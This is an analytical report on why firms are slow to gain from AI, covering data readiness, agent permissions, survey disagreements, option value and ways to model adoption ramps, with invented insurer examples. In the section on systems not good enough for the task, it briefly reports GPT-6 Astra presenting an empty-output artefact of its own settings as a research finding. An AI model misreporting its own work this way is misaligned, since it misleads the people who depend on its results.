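A language model has already learned from a large amount of text, so a firm can use one without any labelled past data of its own. But the model needs the relevant information when it answers, which engineers call its *context*. For Aldwick, that means the claim, the photographs and the policy wording that applied on the day of the leak. If the model receives the wording that replaced it a month later, it may refuse a valid claim.

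A common method, called retrieval-augmented generation, uses a search program to find the relevant passages and add them to the question. The delays come from removing outdated versions of documents and deciding how to divide the current ones so that a search returns whole clauses. A director at a professional services firm told Pereira and colleagues that getting this division right was the most important thing the firm had done.

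The September 2025 *Economic Index* report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined how much context businesses supply. It sorted business customers' requests by task and compared the length of their inputs with the length of Claude's outputs. Customers pay for both, so they have a reason to send no more than the task needs. Across tasks, 1% more input was associated with 0.38% more output, so doubling the input was associated with about 30% more output. Longer outputs tended to come from more complex tasks.

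Anthropic concluded that access to information may limit complex uses of AI more than model ability does. It compares rewriting part of a program with planning how to sell to a major customer. A company usually keeps its code in one place, but much of what it knows about a customer is in the heads of its sales staff.

The argument is plausible, but the numbers support it only indirectly. They come from customers who had already found the information and sent it, so they leave out any firm that gave up because its information was scattered. The length of an answer is also a rough measure of a task's complexity, and the amount of input a task needs doesn't show how long a firm takes to gather it.

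### Permission and know-how for an agent

An *agent* carries out a task in several steps and can act in other systems, for example by making a payment. It needs the same documents as any language model, as well as permission to act and a record of how people do the work.

If Aldwick's agent handles 400 claims a day and consults five systems for each, it makes 2,000 requests a day. Nobody can approve those one by one, so the firm has to write rules in advance about what the agent may read, what it may change and how much it may pay. A senior AI manager told Gopinath and colleagues that manual approval "didn't work before, but it certainly doesn't work going forward". The firm also has to agree on who is accountable for what the agent does, which can take longer than the technical work.

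Firms often have no written record of how their work is done. Claims handlers may know, for example, that one repair firm's invoices always need a second look. A new employee would learn this within weeks by sitting next to a colleague, but for an agent, the team has to watch and interview the handlers and write the rules out.

A regional supermarket chain in the Stanford study replaced its human buyer with an AI agent. The buyer had combined stock levels, sales and suppliers' terms by hand, relying a good deal on instinct. The company built a data platform that drew all three from separate systems and added forecasts for each product in each store. The agent then placed the orders. Waste fell by 40% and empty shelves by 80%. The agent depended on the data platform, and the success of each order was easy to judge because the product sold, expired or ran out.

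Some agents also create data by keeping notes from one task to the next. An architect told Gopinath and colleagues about a coding agent that behaved strangely until the team cleared its memory. Only three of the 16 interviewees discussed this kind of memory in any depth, so it is too early to say how common the problem is.

Firms also tend to prepare their data again for each project. *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations* (2026), a review of research on agents in building and construction, reports that teams did this and that nobody was clearly responsible for the job. Researchers have not yet measured the costs or returns of this preparation on real projects.

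### One company with more than 100 systems

*Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* shows that a company can be ready for one use of AI and not for another. It studies a mid-sized European energy company with more than 100 information systems. In March and April 2025, researchers spent six weeks there, held 16 group interviews across nine departments, and listed 41 possible uses of AI.

Forecasting was among the needs staff raised most often, but the researchers ranked budgeting and forecasting fifth out of six categories because it depended on years of linked records that the company didn't have in a usable form. They ranked writing reports first and searching documents second because the documents already existed and staff could check the results. The company went ahead with demonstrations of two such systems, one that drafts replies to customers' emails and one that searches internal documents.

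The ranking reflects value as well as data readiness. Predicting equipment failures needed much the same data as forecasting, but it came third because failures in the power network are expensive. The researchers ranked the uses by judgement and didn't follow what the company did next. The case is good evidence that data can change the order in which a firm should start its projects, but it doesn't measure the delay.

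### When messy data is no obstacle

Pereira and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against worrying about data. They concluded that messy data doesn't block a project designed around it. Only 6% of the successful projects they studied had data fully ready for AI. Among projects where they could judge how the data was organised, 59% had it scattered among systems owned by different teams and 16% had it all in one place. Firms that connected scattered sources did as well as firms that had centralised them.

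Language models did much of the data repair. In 88% of cases, they let firms use previously inaccessible data, such as recorded calls, scanned forms and old program code. One telecoms company built a separate document collection for each type of equipment and let its agents search them all without merging the underlying data.

A construction company provides the clearest example of designing around bad data. Its technicians ordered parts by paper form, email and spreadsheet, and the parts catalogue had errors of its own. The team built a process in four steps:

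1. Software extracted the text of each request, with a second method for cases where the scanning software failed.
2. A language model removed stray characters and other errors.
3. The system matched each request to the closest item in the catalogue, without requiring an exact match.
4. People dealt with the requests that the system couldn't match.

The team had stopped aiming for perfect accuracy and asked "what does good enough look like?" The company spent between $500,000 and $1 million. Its 30% productivity gain is a projection over three to five years, so the case shows that the method can work but not yet how large the return is.

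In *Why data readiness is now a strategic imperative for businesses*, Campbell advises firms to centralise their data into a "single source of truth" for training AI. Campbell runs the data business of Capgemini, a consultancy that sells such work. A firm that only wants to search its contracts or read its invoices could spend years on centralisation it doesn't need for that project, and adding those years to a forecast would badly overstate the delay.

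But messy data can delay a project without blocking it. Most projects in the same study had moderate to severe data problems, and designing around them took work. One executive reported that "all the hard work is in process documentation and data architecture". In Aldwick's example, a language model that halved the work of joining, correcting and labelling data would save five of the 35 weeks, but getting permissions and waiting for the IT release would take as long as before.

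The sample also leaves out any project that bad data killed, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge.

### What language models can't repair

Ma and colleagues tested how well AI copes with messy company data. They spread 17 public datasets over several databases and damaged them in ways they had seen in real companies, with mismatched codes and facts buried in free text. They then asked three leading agents 104 questions, each with one correct answer. The best agent answered correctly 57% of the time on a single attempt. Stronger models have come out since, so a current agent would probably do better.

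The types of mistake are more useful to an estimator than the score. Agents usually found the right data, and only 11% of wrong answers came from looking in the wrong place. Most came from mistakes in planning the calculation or carrying it out. For example, a search for "male" in one medical dataset also matched "female". Agents could have avoided many of these mistakes by having a language model read the text instead of searching for fixed patterns, which supports the Stanford advice about design.

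Written notes about the damaged data helped little, changing an agent's overall accuracy by at most five percentage points. On a dataset of government contracts, however, agents without the notes never discovered that the codes were corrupted and confidently gave wrong answers. A firm might not notice such errors for months, so a project that launches quickly can still be slow to produce a real gain.

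Three problems remain even if the model does the cleaning perfectly:

- **Missing records.** A product owner who analyses vehicle data told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe crashes destroy the equipment that records them. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the 10% that matter most, which cause 95% of fatal accidents. No model can recover a measurement that nobody made.
- **Conflicting definitions.** Aldwick's claims department may call a claim closed when it approves the payment, and finance when the money leaves the bank. Both records are accurate, and managers have to choose between them. Ma and colleagues reworded any ambiguous question until it had one correct answer, so their test leaves this problem out.
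- **Access rights.** The retail bank that had banned software outside its firewall solved this by design. It now replaces customers' names and the sums of money with invented ones before sending a request to an outside model, then puts the real ones back into the reply. Building this protection took years, but later projects can reuse it.

An estimator should expect short delays when the firm already has the information in documents and can legally use it. Delays are longest when the firm lacks historical data, and it can shorten them only by starting to collect the data sooner.

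### Why surveys of data readiness disagree

Many organisations published surveys of data readiness in 2026, and the results vary so widely that they could support almost any estimate. PYMNTS's *Scaling Enterprise AI* (2026) draws on a February survey of 65 senior technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of them, 99% were confident in their data governance, but only 15% had mostly integrated their data across the company.

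The two answers are compatible, because a company can have clear rules about who may use its data while the data remains in separate systems. The executives were also partly rating their own work. 15% of 65 is about ten people, so even if the sample were random, the true share could be between about 9% and 26%.

*AI projects stalling because organisations aren't data-ready* (Page, 2026) reports a survey by Iron Mountain in which over 86% of companies had delayed or cancelled AI projects in the past year because of concerns about data. Iron Mountain sells information management, so it benefits if companies worry about their records. The figure counts companies with at least one affected project, so the share of projects affected could be much lower. If each company ran ten projects and each project independently had an 18% chance of being delayed or cancelled for this reason, about 86% of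 companies would report at least one.

| Source | Who or what the figure describes | What counts as ready | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | Large US companies | Confident in data governance | 99% |
| Page | Companies in Iron Mountain's survey | "Digitised and structured" | 39% |
| Campbell | Organisations | High maturity in any aspect of data readiness | Under 20% |
| PYMNTS | Large US companies | Data mostly integrated | 15% |
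| Pereira and colleagues | Successful AI projects | Data fully ready for AI | 6% |

Surveys of the same firms could produce a range this wide just by setting different thresholds for data readiness. Suppose 60% of firms would pass on each of its four parts (quality, completeness, accessibility and governance), and passing on one part makes a firm no more likely to pass on another. About 97% of firms would then pass on at least one part, but only 13% would pass on all four.

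A firm can also name data as a problem and still gain from AI. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey of over 500 technical leaders, 42% named data quality as a challenge, while 80% reported that their investments in agents were already paying off. Anthropic sells the models that such agents use, so its commercial interest is the opposite of Iron Mountain's.

Survey figures that measure time are the most useful for estimating delays. Iron Mountain reported that four in ten organisations spend at least 41% of an AI project's timeline preparing data by hand. A project that spends 41% of its time this way takes about 1.7 times as long as it would with no preparation. Better data could save at most that extra time, since some preparation is always necessary and some can overlap with other work.

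None of these surveys asked about a particular use of AI, so none can supply a readiness score for a firm's project.

### Scoring the data for one use

The most reliable test is to try to do by hand what the system will have to do. For the claims project, an assessor picks 50 recent claims at random and asks staff to assemble everything the system would need for each one. The assessor notes what is missing, what is wrong and how many days each request for access takes. Suppose two files lack a document and another 13 have the wrong repair code. That leaves 35 usable files, or 70%. With a sample of 50, the share of usable files among all recent claims is probably between 56% and 81%.

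The system may be worth launching for 70% of claims if staff can handle the rest. The gain would be smaller at first but would come sooner than if the firm waited to correct everything.

The assessor then scores each of the four parts of data readiness. A part scores 1 if the data is usable now and 0.5 if it needs work that the firm knows how to do. It scores 0 if the data doesn't exist, or if nobody knows how to get it or whether the firm is allowed to use it. The table shows the scores for three possible projects at Aldwick.

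| | Answering staff questions about policies | Settling routine claims | Predicting fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Lawyers have checked the wording: 1 | 13 of 50 files have wrong codes: 0.5 | Investigators used two definitions of fraud: 0.5 |
| Completeness | Every policy is on file: 1 | 48 of 50 files have every document: 1 | Outcomes exist only for claims that somebody investigated: 0 |
| Accessibility | A fifth are scans that need converting: 0.5 | No live link to payments yet: 0.5 | Two systems, which staff can export: 0.5 |
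| Governance | The legal department has approved it: 1 | Lawyers are still reviewing health details: 0.5 | Approved for research but not for decisions: 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.88** | **0.63** | **0.38** |
| **Lowest** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0** |

As with change capacity, the lowest score matters as much as the average. The fraud project can't start properly until Aldwick has investigated a random selection of claims, because a model trained only on suspicious-looking claims would learn little about frauds that don't look suspicious. The assessor should write down how many months the investigation would take, since the score of 0 doesn't show this.

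Each score also needs a date and the type of AI it applies to. An archive of scanned letters might have scored 0 for an older system that could read only neat tables, but the same archive could score 1 today.

The common mistake is to give the whole firm a single score. The average across Aldwick's three projects is 0.63, which matches the claims project but is wrong for the other two. A modeller who used it for all three would needlessly delay the policy questions and expect a fraud model from a firm with no usable history of fraud. If someone else has supplied a single score for the firm, the estimator should ask which use it refers to. If it refers to no particular use, the estimator should leave it out of the calculation. Checking 50 files from the actual project will give a better score within days.

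## Check whether something else is causing the delay

A firm with low readiness scores has obstacles, but they may not be what caused its wait. Brenton, the less prepared of the two insurers, could appoint a project director and win over its lawyers, and still find that no system on sale settles claims accurately enough. An estimator who attributed the whole delay to low readiness would then overstate how much time better preparation can save.

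### Systems that aren't good enough for the task

When AI can't do a task to the standard a firm needs, being well prepared doesn't shorten the firm's wait. The simplest check is to try AI on the firm's own work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recommends choosing tasks staff do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. When Anson Ho, one of its researchers, tried this on his own job in February 2026, the AI failed every task.

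By the autumn the group had extended the test to more of its regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results against the requirements it sets for its own employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models each met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

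Unreadiness probably doesn't explain these failures, because Epoch's staff study AI professionally. Better data wouldn't have prevented some of the mistakes either. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

AI that scores 65% can still save a firm time, although Hong and colleagues point out that a person would have to check and fix every output. If a task takes ten hours by hand, and checking and fixing an AI draft takes four, the firm saves six hours even though the system never passes the test. Unreliable AI therefore delays the gain only where checking and fixing take about as long as doing the work by hand.

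Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who tests new models, is more impressed by the same system. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He says the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. They are probably also harder for a firm's checkers to catch.

If unreliable AI is causing the delay, the same tasks should be delayed at every firm. An MIT study reported in Fortune (2026) found that AI succeeded less often at skilled legal and IT work than at the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance workers. Legal teams should then be slow to get value from AI at both well-run and badly run firms. The delay should also end when a better model arrives, even if the firm does not reorganise. This has already happened with one task at Epoch, which dropped basic charts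 from its test and now partly automates them because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one in one try.

Aldwick can run its own check with the 35 complete claim files it found in its sample of 50. If experienced handlers would overturn ten of the system's 35 decisions, the system is at fault, since the files had everything it needed. If they would overturn only one, the reason for the delay probably lies elsewhere. (One error in 35 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%, so this test can only rule out a hopeless system.)

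### Gains too small to notice

The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast, which first circulated in 2024, is the best-known case for expecting little. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies three numbers to get the gain in total factor productivity over ten years:

share of tasks AI could affect × share of those worth automating within ten years × cost saving on each

Multiplying 19.9%, 23% and 14.4% gives 0.66%. Allowing for later tasks being harder for AI to learn lowers this to 0.53%. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu expected US output to be about 1% higher as a result and called the effect "nontrivial, but modest".

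Newer AI models have made some of these inputs out of date. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation, with gains measured in experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers and then projected forward. It multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1% and by labour's 57% share of costs, which gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

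That is thirty times Acemoglu's figure, but much of the difference comes from two choices. The later calculation leaves out the 23%, so it assumes that every task AI could affect will be worth automating. It also treats a 175.1% productivity effect as a cost saving, though labour costs can't fall by more than 100%. If that figure is the rise in output per hour, each task needs 64% less labour. Using 64% instead gives about 7%, and restoring the 23% gives about 1.7%. Better models therefore raise the forecast, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many tasks will be worth automating.

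Barr argues that some firms can gain a lot from AI even when the national average gain is small, because the average includes firms that never adopt AI and those whose projects fail. Barr also cites research in which the most productive tenth of firms in an industry got almost twice as much from the same inputs as the least productive tenth. That spread existed long before AI, so it doesn't show that the leaders will gain more from AI. Barr's point that a firm can profit by taking customers from slower rivals is stronger, because that gain doesn't appear in a national total.

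A firm can apply Acemoglu's multiplication to its own costs. If claims handling makes up 8% of an insurer's costs, and a system could do half of that work at a 40% saving, the insurer can save at most 1.6% of its total costs, however much it improves its readiness.

A small gain is easily mistaken for a late one. Suppose a department's monthly output varies randomly by about 5%, and a new system raises it by 1%. The department would need about 400 months of figures from before the launch and another 400 from after it to be reasonably sure of detecting the improvement. If the gain is simply small, it should be small even at firms with good data and heavy use. If unreadiness is the cause, those firms should be well ahead, and the firm still waiting for gains should have few regular users.

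### Rules, liability and price

Some delays come from outside the firm. In their interviews, Yu and Talwalkar found that people in journalism, law and the public sector used AI to search and organise documents, but doctors seldom did, although they spend much of their time reading patients' histories. One interviewee in medicine didn't want instructions from an algorithm whose makers accepted none of the liability.

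Liability can't be the whole explanation, because lawyers are also liable for their mistakes and they use these tools. The interviewees in medicine had other reasons for holding back, such as the availability of well-tested risk scores and doubts about safety. Only six of the 16 people interviewed worked in medicine, so the comparison suggests possible causes but doesn't show which matters most.

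Price can also cause the delay. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judge that Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. For example, if a handler's time on a simple claim costs $2, and the system costs $1.50 to run and its output $0.60 to check, the firm loses $0.10 per claim by using it. Yu and colleagues add that most uses don't pay if a firm has to build its own model, so many firms have to wait until general-purpose models are accurate enough.

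An external cause usually leaves dated evidence, such as the day a firm applied for approval and the day the regulator replied. If regulation is causing the delay, the firm should also be quicker to adopt tools that the rules don't cover. If a bank takes two years to introduce a customer chatbot and just as long to introduce a tool that books meeting rooms, its regulator isn't the main problem. If price is causing the delay, the firm should start using the tool when the price falls, but staff at an unready firm may not use it even if it's free.

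Both kinds of delay can affect the same project. If the fastest bank under the same regulator got through compliance in five months and another bank took nine, five months is a fair estimate of the time the rules require. At most four months of the second bank's delay are due to the bank itself.

### When waiting is the better choice

A firm may also be right to wait. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain why postponing a project can be worthwhile even when the firm expects it to make money. If the firm can't recover its spending and will know more next year, investing today gives up the chance to avoid a bad outcome. They call the value of that chance the *option value* of waiting.

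Suppose a project costs $1 million, mostly for training and redesign that the firm can't resell, and brings in $150,000 in its first year. There is a 50% chance that the system can handle difficult cases, and everyone will know whether it can by the end of that year. The later gains will be worth $1.8 million at that point if it can and $400,000 if it can't, an average of $1.1 million. The firm discounts future money at 10% a year. The table is in thousands of dollars.

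| Choice | Calculation | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | −1,000 + (150 + 1,100) ÷ 1.1 | 136 |
| Wait a year, and invest only if the system handles difficult cases | 0.5 × (1,800 − 1,000) ÷ 1.1 | 364 |

Investing now looks profitable, but waiting is worth $228,000 more because a firm that waits never pays for the bad outcome. Investing now would be the better choice only if the first year's gain exceeded $400,000.

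The advantage depends on what the firm will learn by waiting. If it doubts that its staff will use the system or that its records are good enough, a year of doing nothing won't resolve the doubt. The firm would invest next year knowing no more than it does today, and waiting would be worth only $91,000. If a $100,000 pilot could answer the question within the year, the pilot would be worth $264,000, more than either investing now or waiting without one. Waiting is therefore a good response to uncertainty about the technology, but a firm that is unsure about its own staff or records has reason to run a trial.

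Falling prices are a reason to wait, but the savings can be smaller than the gains a firm gives up. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. The cost of training staff doesn't fall with the price of computing, however. If computing makes up $200,000 of the $1 million and its price halves in a year, waiting saves $100,000 and gives up $150,000 of gains.

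Risk is another reason to go slowly. Yu and colleagues cite a model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which it is best to adopt a powerful technology gradually at first, then faster as time passes without a disaster, and to start more slowly if the technology improves faster. The model describes what is best for society, but firms don't bear all the harm they cause, so a self-interested firm would probably adopt the technology sooner.

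A firm that is waiting on purpose can name what it is waiting for, such as a certain error rate or price, and checks for it regularly. It also continues preparation that will be useful whichever system it buys, such as correcting its customer records. If nobody has tested a system for a year and managers still say the technology is immature, the delay is more likely due to unreadiness.

The modeller must not count deliberate waiting as a loss. In the example, the firm that waits earns nothing in the first year, so it looks slower than one that invests immediately, but waiting was the better decision.

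### Comparing firms and comparing systems

Comparing the same system at several firms shows how the firm affects the delay, while comparing several systems at one firm, with the same staff and data, shows how the technology affects it. The table shows invented results for both insurers and a third, Carrow, in months from the start of each project to its first measurable gain.

| | Aldwick | Brenton | Carrow |
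|---|---|---|---|
| Answering staff questions about policies | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Settling routine claims | 11 | 17 | 10 |
| Deciding complaints with no human check | None after 24 | None after 24 | None after 24 |

Brenton takes five or six months longer than Aldwick on each of the first two systems, which suggests a problem at Brenton. All three insurers have failed with complaints, so the cause there is more likely to be the technology or the rules on complaints. If Brenton had been late only with claims, its claims data would be the first thing to check.

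Published research usually covers only one side of such a table. Epoch's test compared six models within one organisation, and the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the choice of model can matter there. The Copilot experiment covered one assistant at many firms, and use varied so widely that something about the firms must have mattered too. Neither study can show how much of a particular delay comes from the AI tool and how much from the firm.

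The comparison has to be between similar uses of AI. Two insurers may buy the same product but use it for different tasks, such as car claims at one and injury claims at the other. The order of projects also matters, because a firm's second system usually benefits from what the firm learned on the first.

### Why readiness and success go together anyway

Surveys often find that firms with better data or more committed leaders get more from AI. This could happen even if readiness made no difference, because well-run firms tend to do many things well. In the invented example below, 60% of well-run firms and 20% of badly run firms succeed with AI, whatever the state of their data. Firms with usable data still succeed more often, because more of them are well run.

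| | Usable data | Unusable data |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms | 48 of 80 succeed (60%) | 12 of 20 succeed (60%) |
| Badly run firms | 4 of 20 succeed (20%) | 16 of 80 succeed (20%) |
| **All firms** | **52 of 100 (52%)** | **28 of 100 (28%)** |

In a survey that recorded only data and success, firms with usable data would succeed almost twice as often, but a consultant would be wrong here to promise the same improvement to anyone who cleaned up their records. This problem is called *confounding*, in which a third factor produces a link between two others. Researchers can adjust for quality of management when they have measured it, but not for differences they haven't thought of.

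Success can also improve readiness. Once claims handlers find that a system saves them time, they correct records for it, and managers pay for a data team. Researchers who survey the firm a year later will find good data and satisfied staff, and may mistake these for the cause of the success. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which employees who clearly understood their organisation's plan for AI were more likely to use AI often. A clear plan may encourage people to use AI, but people who use it every day are also more likely to know the plan.

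This *reverse causation* can hide a gain as well as exaggerate one. Yu and colleagues suggest that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. Such firms might improve substantially and still look no better than firms without AI.

Executives' explanations after a failure are weaker evidence still. A manager who chose the wrong project has a reason to blame the data, and so does the company that sold the system. Dated records made during the project are better evidence. If the project log shows 14 weeks of waiting for a legal decision and two weeks of fixing records, the estimator should trust the log over a manager's recollection that "the data was a mess".

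### Designs that could settle the cause

An experiment would be the most convincing test. A retailer with 200 branches could give them all the same system and choose half at random to receive two months of data repair and staff training first. The difference in time to value between the two groups would be the effect of preparation. Time to value should include the two months of preparation, and the comparison should include branches that stall.

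If time to value typically varies by five months from branch to branch, the retailer needs about 100 branches in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a two-month difference. With 20 in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than four months. The experiment also can't measure the effect of leadership, because all the branches have the same chief executive. For that, researchers would have to randomise whole firms, as the experiments on management practices in Indian textile plants and AI training in start-ups did.

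A firm that can't leave any branch unprepared can prepare them all in random order, using the branches still waiting their turn as the comparison. Researchers can also use changes imposed from outside, such as a law that makes some firms keep better records. They would compare the change in those firms' waits with the change at similar firms the law doesn't cover. This works only if waits in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

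A single firm rarely has enough cases for any of these. But it can run the system on hand-prepared files and compare itself with the fastest similar firm. Together, these two checks will often rule out one or two causes.

### Whether better models shorten the wait

Researchers and economists disagree about how better models will affect the lag. Some expect it to shrink because better models need less preparation. Models can already read much of the messy data that firms once had to clean, and they are making fewer mistakes. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task once AI can do it to a human standard, as Epoch's staff did with basic charts.

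The technical progress behind this view is real. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best system matched the professional on 2.5% of projects (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about twice the score of Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. However, a freelance project comes with a brief and the necessary files, so the index doesn't measure the months that firms spend finding data and getting permission.

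Acemoglu holds the opposite view in a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化*. He argues that the more a technology can transform work, the slower its progress, because many organisations have to make many changes. He forecasts that AI will be able to take over less than 5% of work completely within ten years. As an example of slow progress, he cites the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95% accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers almost no benefit for two decades.

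Acemoglu attributes the delay in that example to a company takeover, poor choice of market and compatibility problems. These are the sellers' failings rather than the buyers', so the example supports a different point from the one about reorganisation. The electrification of factories is a better example, since the largest gains came only after owners had rebuilt their plants around the new motors.

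Acemoglu has since accepted part of the case for faster progress. In an interview quoted by MIT News, he saw an acceleration around the turn of 2026 and called AI agents "certainly much better" at coding and simple cognitive tasks. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an October 2026 interview in which he acknowledged that agents had arrived sooner than expected but said firms were still slow to use them in production. Slow use so soon after the new models arrived is weak evidence for either side, because even firms that move quickly need some months to respond.

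Both views can be right because they concern different dates. A better model can bring the first gain sooner but move the midpoint later by making a complete reorganisation worthwhile. The table shows invented monthly gains, in thousands of dollars, for a department that uses an older model for small jobs and for the same department if it rebuilds its work around a newer model.

| Month | Older model, small jobs only | Newer model, department rebuilt |
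|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 40 |
| 12 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 30 | 20 | 200 |

With the older model, the department is past its midpoint, half of its run-rate value, by month 3. With the newer model, whose run-rate value is $200,000, it doesn't reach the midpoint until month 20. The lag has grown by at least 17 months, yet the department earns more with the newer model in every month shown. An estimator who compares midpoints but not run-rate values would conclude that the better model had made things worse.

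The evidence from 2026 suggests that better models bring a first gain sooner where the task is well defined and the documents already exist. It gives little reason to expect firms to reorganise faster, since a better model doesn't change a fraud team's routines or make executives meet more often. Nobody has yet published a comparison of time to value for similar projects on older and newer models.

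The retailer's experiment could also test whether better models reduce the need for preparation if it randomised which model each branch used. Suppose unprepared branches take 18 months with the older model and prepared ones take 10. If the newer model cuts these times to 9 and 7, preparation saves only two months instead of eight, and better models are replacing it. If the newer model cuts them to 16 and 6 instead, preparation saves ten months and has become more valuable. Until somebody runs such a test, estimates should rely most on projects that used recent models, and a firm should repeat its check on hand-prepared files whenever it changes models.

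## Choose how readiness enters the model

Aldwick scored 0.70 for change capacity and 0.63 for the data behind its claims project. A modeller using these scores has to decide whether a low score reduces the eventual gain, postpones it, slows its growth, or raises the risk that it never arrives. This choice leads to very different forecasts from the same two scores, and there is little data to show which is right.

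All of these choices alter the same calculation. If V is the run-rate value, a fully ready firm gains V × R(t) in month t, where R(t) is the ramp:

R(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t50)))

Here t50 is the midpoint and k is the *steepness*. The gain takes about 4.4/k months to rise from 10% to 90% of the run-rate value. Barr uses a midpoint of 18 months and a steepness of 0.18, so the rise takes about 24 months.

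### Less value, or the same value later

A haircut multiplies the whole ramp by a fixed fraction, h:

gain = V × h × R(t)

A 30% haircut sets h to 0.7. A haircut suits a permanent obstacle, such as records that nobody kept or a tool that some staff will never use. The evidence for it would be unready firms whose gains had levelled off below those of ready firms.

A delay factor, D, moves the midpoint instead:

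gain = V × R(t), with t50 = 18 × D

Modelling readiness as a delay suits an obstacle that the firm can remove given time, such as a slow legal review or customer records that need matching. The evidence for a delay would be unready firms eventually catching up with ready ones. Researchers would have to follow both groups until their gains levelled off, and nobody has yet done this for AI.

First-year figures aren't enough to tell a haircut from a delay. Suppose a firm is getting 18% of the expected run-rate value in month 12, when a ready firm would be getting 25%. Either a 30% haircut or a delay of two and a half months would explain the shortfall. By month 24, the firm would be getting 52% with the haircut or 65% with the delay. By month 36, it would be getting 67% or 94%. A modeller with only a year of figures should calculate the forecast both ways.

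### A slower climb

Low readiness could also make the ramp flatter, by multiplying the steepness by a fraction, s:

gain = V × R(t), with k = 0.18 × s

If s is 0.7, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 35 months instead of 24. This suits a firm whose first team starts on time but whose other teams take up the system slowly.

Flattening the ramp without moving the midpoint has the odd result of putting the unready firm ahead for the first 18 months. In month 6, for example, the flatter ramp gives 18% of the run-rate value and the normal one gives 10%. A modeller who flattens the ramp should therefore also move the midpoint later.

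A firm needs to know when the gain reached 10% and 50% of its run-rate value to tell a flatter ramp from a later one. These dates are about 12 months apart with Barr's steepness, however late the midpoint is, and about 17 months apart with the flatter ramp.

Yu and colleagues describe adoption among large US companies outside the technology sector as slow but accelerating. Acceleration fits either a later midpoint or a flatter ramp, because both curves accelerate until their midpoints. Their figures also count companies, so they don't show how the gain grows at any one firm.

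### The weakest input

The choices so far leave open how to combine a weak score with a strong one. With an ordinary average, good data makes up for poor change capacity. With a *bottleneck*, it mostly doesn't, because the weakest input limits the whole. Economists write this as a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

b = (w₁ × s₁^(−ρ) + w₂ × s₂^(−ρ))^(−1/ρ)

The two scores are s₁ and s₂, and their weights, w₁ and w₂, add up to 1. The parameter ρ sets how severe the bottleneck is. When ρ is −1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average, and as ρ grows, the result approaches the lower score.

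Suppose the scores are 0.3 and 0.9, the weights are equal and ρ is 5. Then 0.3^(−5) is about 411.5 and 0.9^(−5) is about 1.7, so their average is 206.6. Raising that to the power −1/5 gives 0.34, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60.

Under this formula, improving the weakest input raises the result most. Raising the 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 leaves the result at 0.34, while raising the 0.3 to 0.4 lifts it to 0.46. The result is less sensitive to ρ: it is 0.37 when ρ is 3 and 0.33 when ρ is 8.

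A modeller can multiply the value by the readiness score b, which reduces it, or divide the midpoint by b, which delays it. Readiness would look like a bottleneck if projects scoring 0.3 on one measure and 0.9 on the other did hardly better than projects scoring 0.3 on both. The fully linked retailer in Agrawal and colleagues' model fits this pattern only because the model assumes it, so it doesn't show how common such firms are.

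### The risk of stalling

None of these formulas includes a project that the firm gives up. If a project has the same small risk, r, of stalling each month, the share still alive after t months is:

S(t) = e^(−r × t)

With a risk of 1% a month, a delay that moves the midpoint from month 18 to month 27 also reduces the share of projects that survive to the midpoint from 84% to 76%. If low readiness also doubles the monthly risk, only 58% survive to month 27.

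A firm can estimate its monthly risk of abandoning a project from its records by dividing the number of projects it abandoned by the total months its projects ran. Four abandoned projects in 400 project-months give 1% a month, which is too low for a pilot. In Gartner's figures, 48% of projects reach production, after eight months on average, which implies a risk of about 9% a month if the risk is constant. The risk probably falls after production, so a modeller could use a high rate until then and a lower one afterwards.

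The table shows the monthly gain under each choice, as a percentage of the ready firm's run-rate value. The stall risk ends at the midpoint, and its row is an average over many projects.

| | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 27 | Month 36 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully ready firm | 10 | 25 | 50 | 83 | 96 | 100 |
| 30% haircut | 7 | 18 | 35 | 58 | 67 | 70 |
| Delay factor of 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 17 | 50 | 83 | 100 |
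| Ramp 30% flatter | 18 | 32 | 50 | 76 | 91 | 100 |
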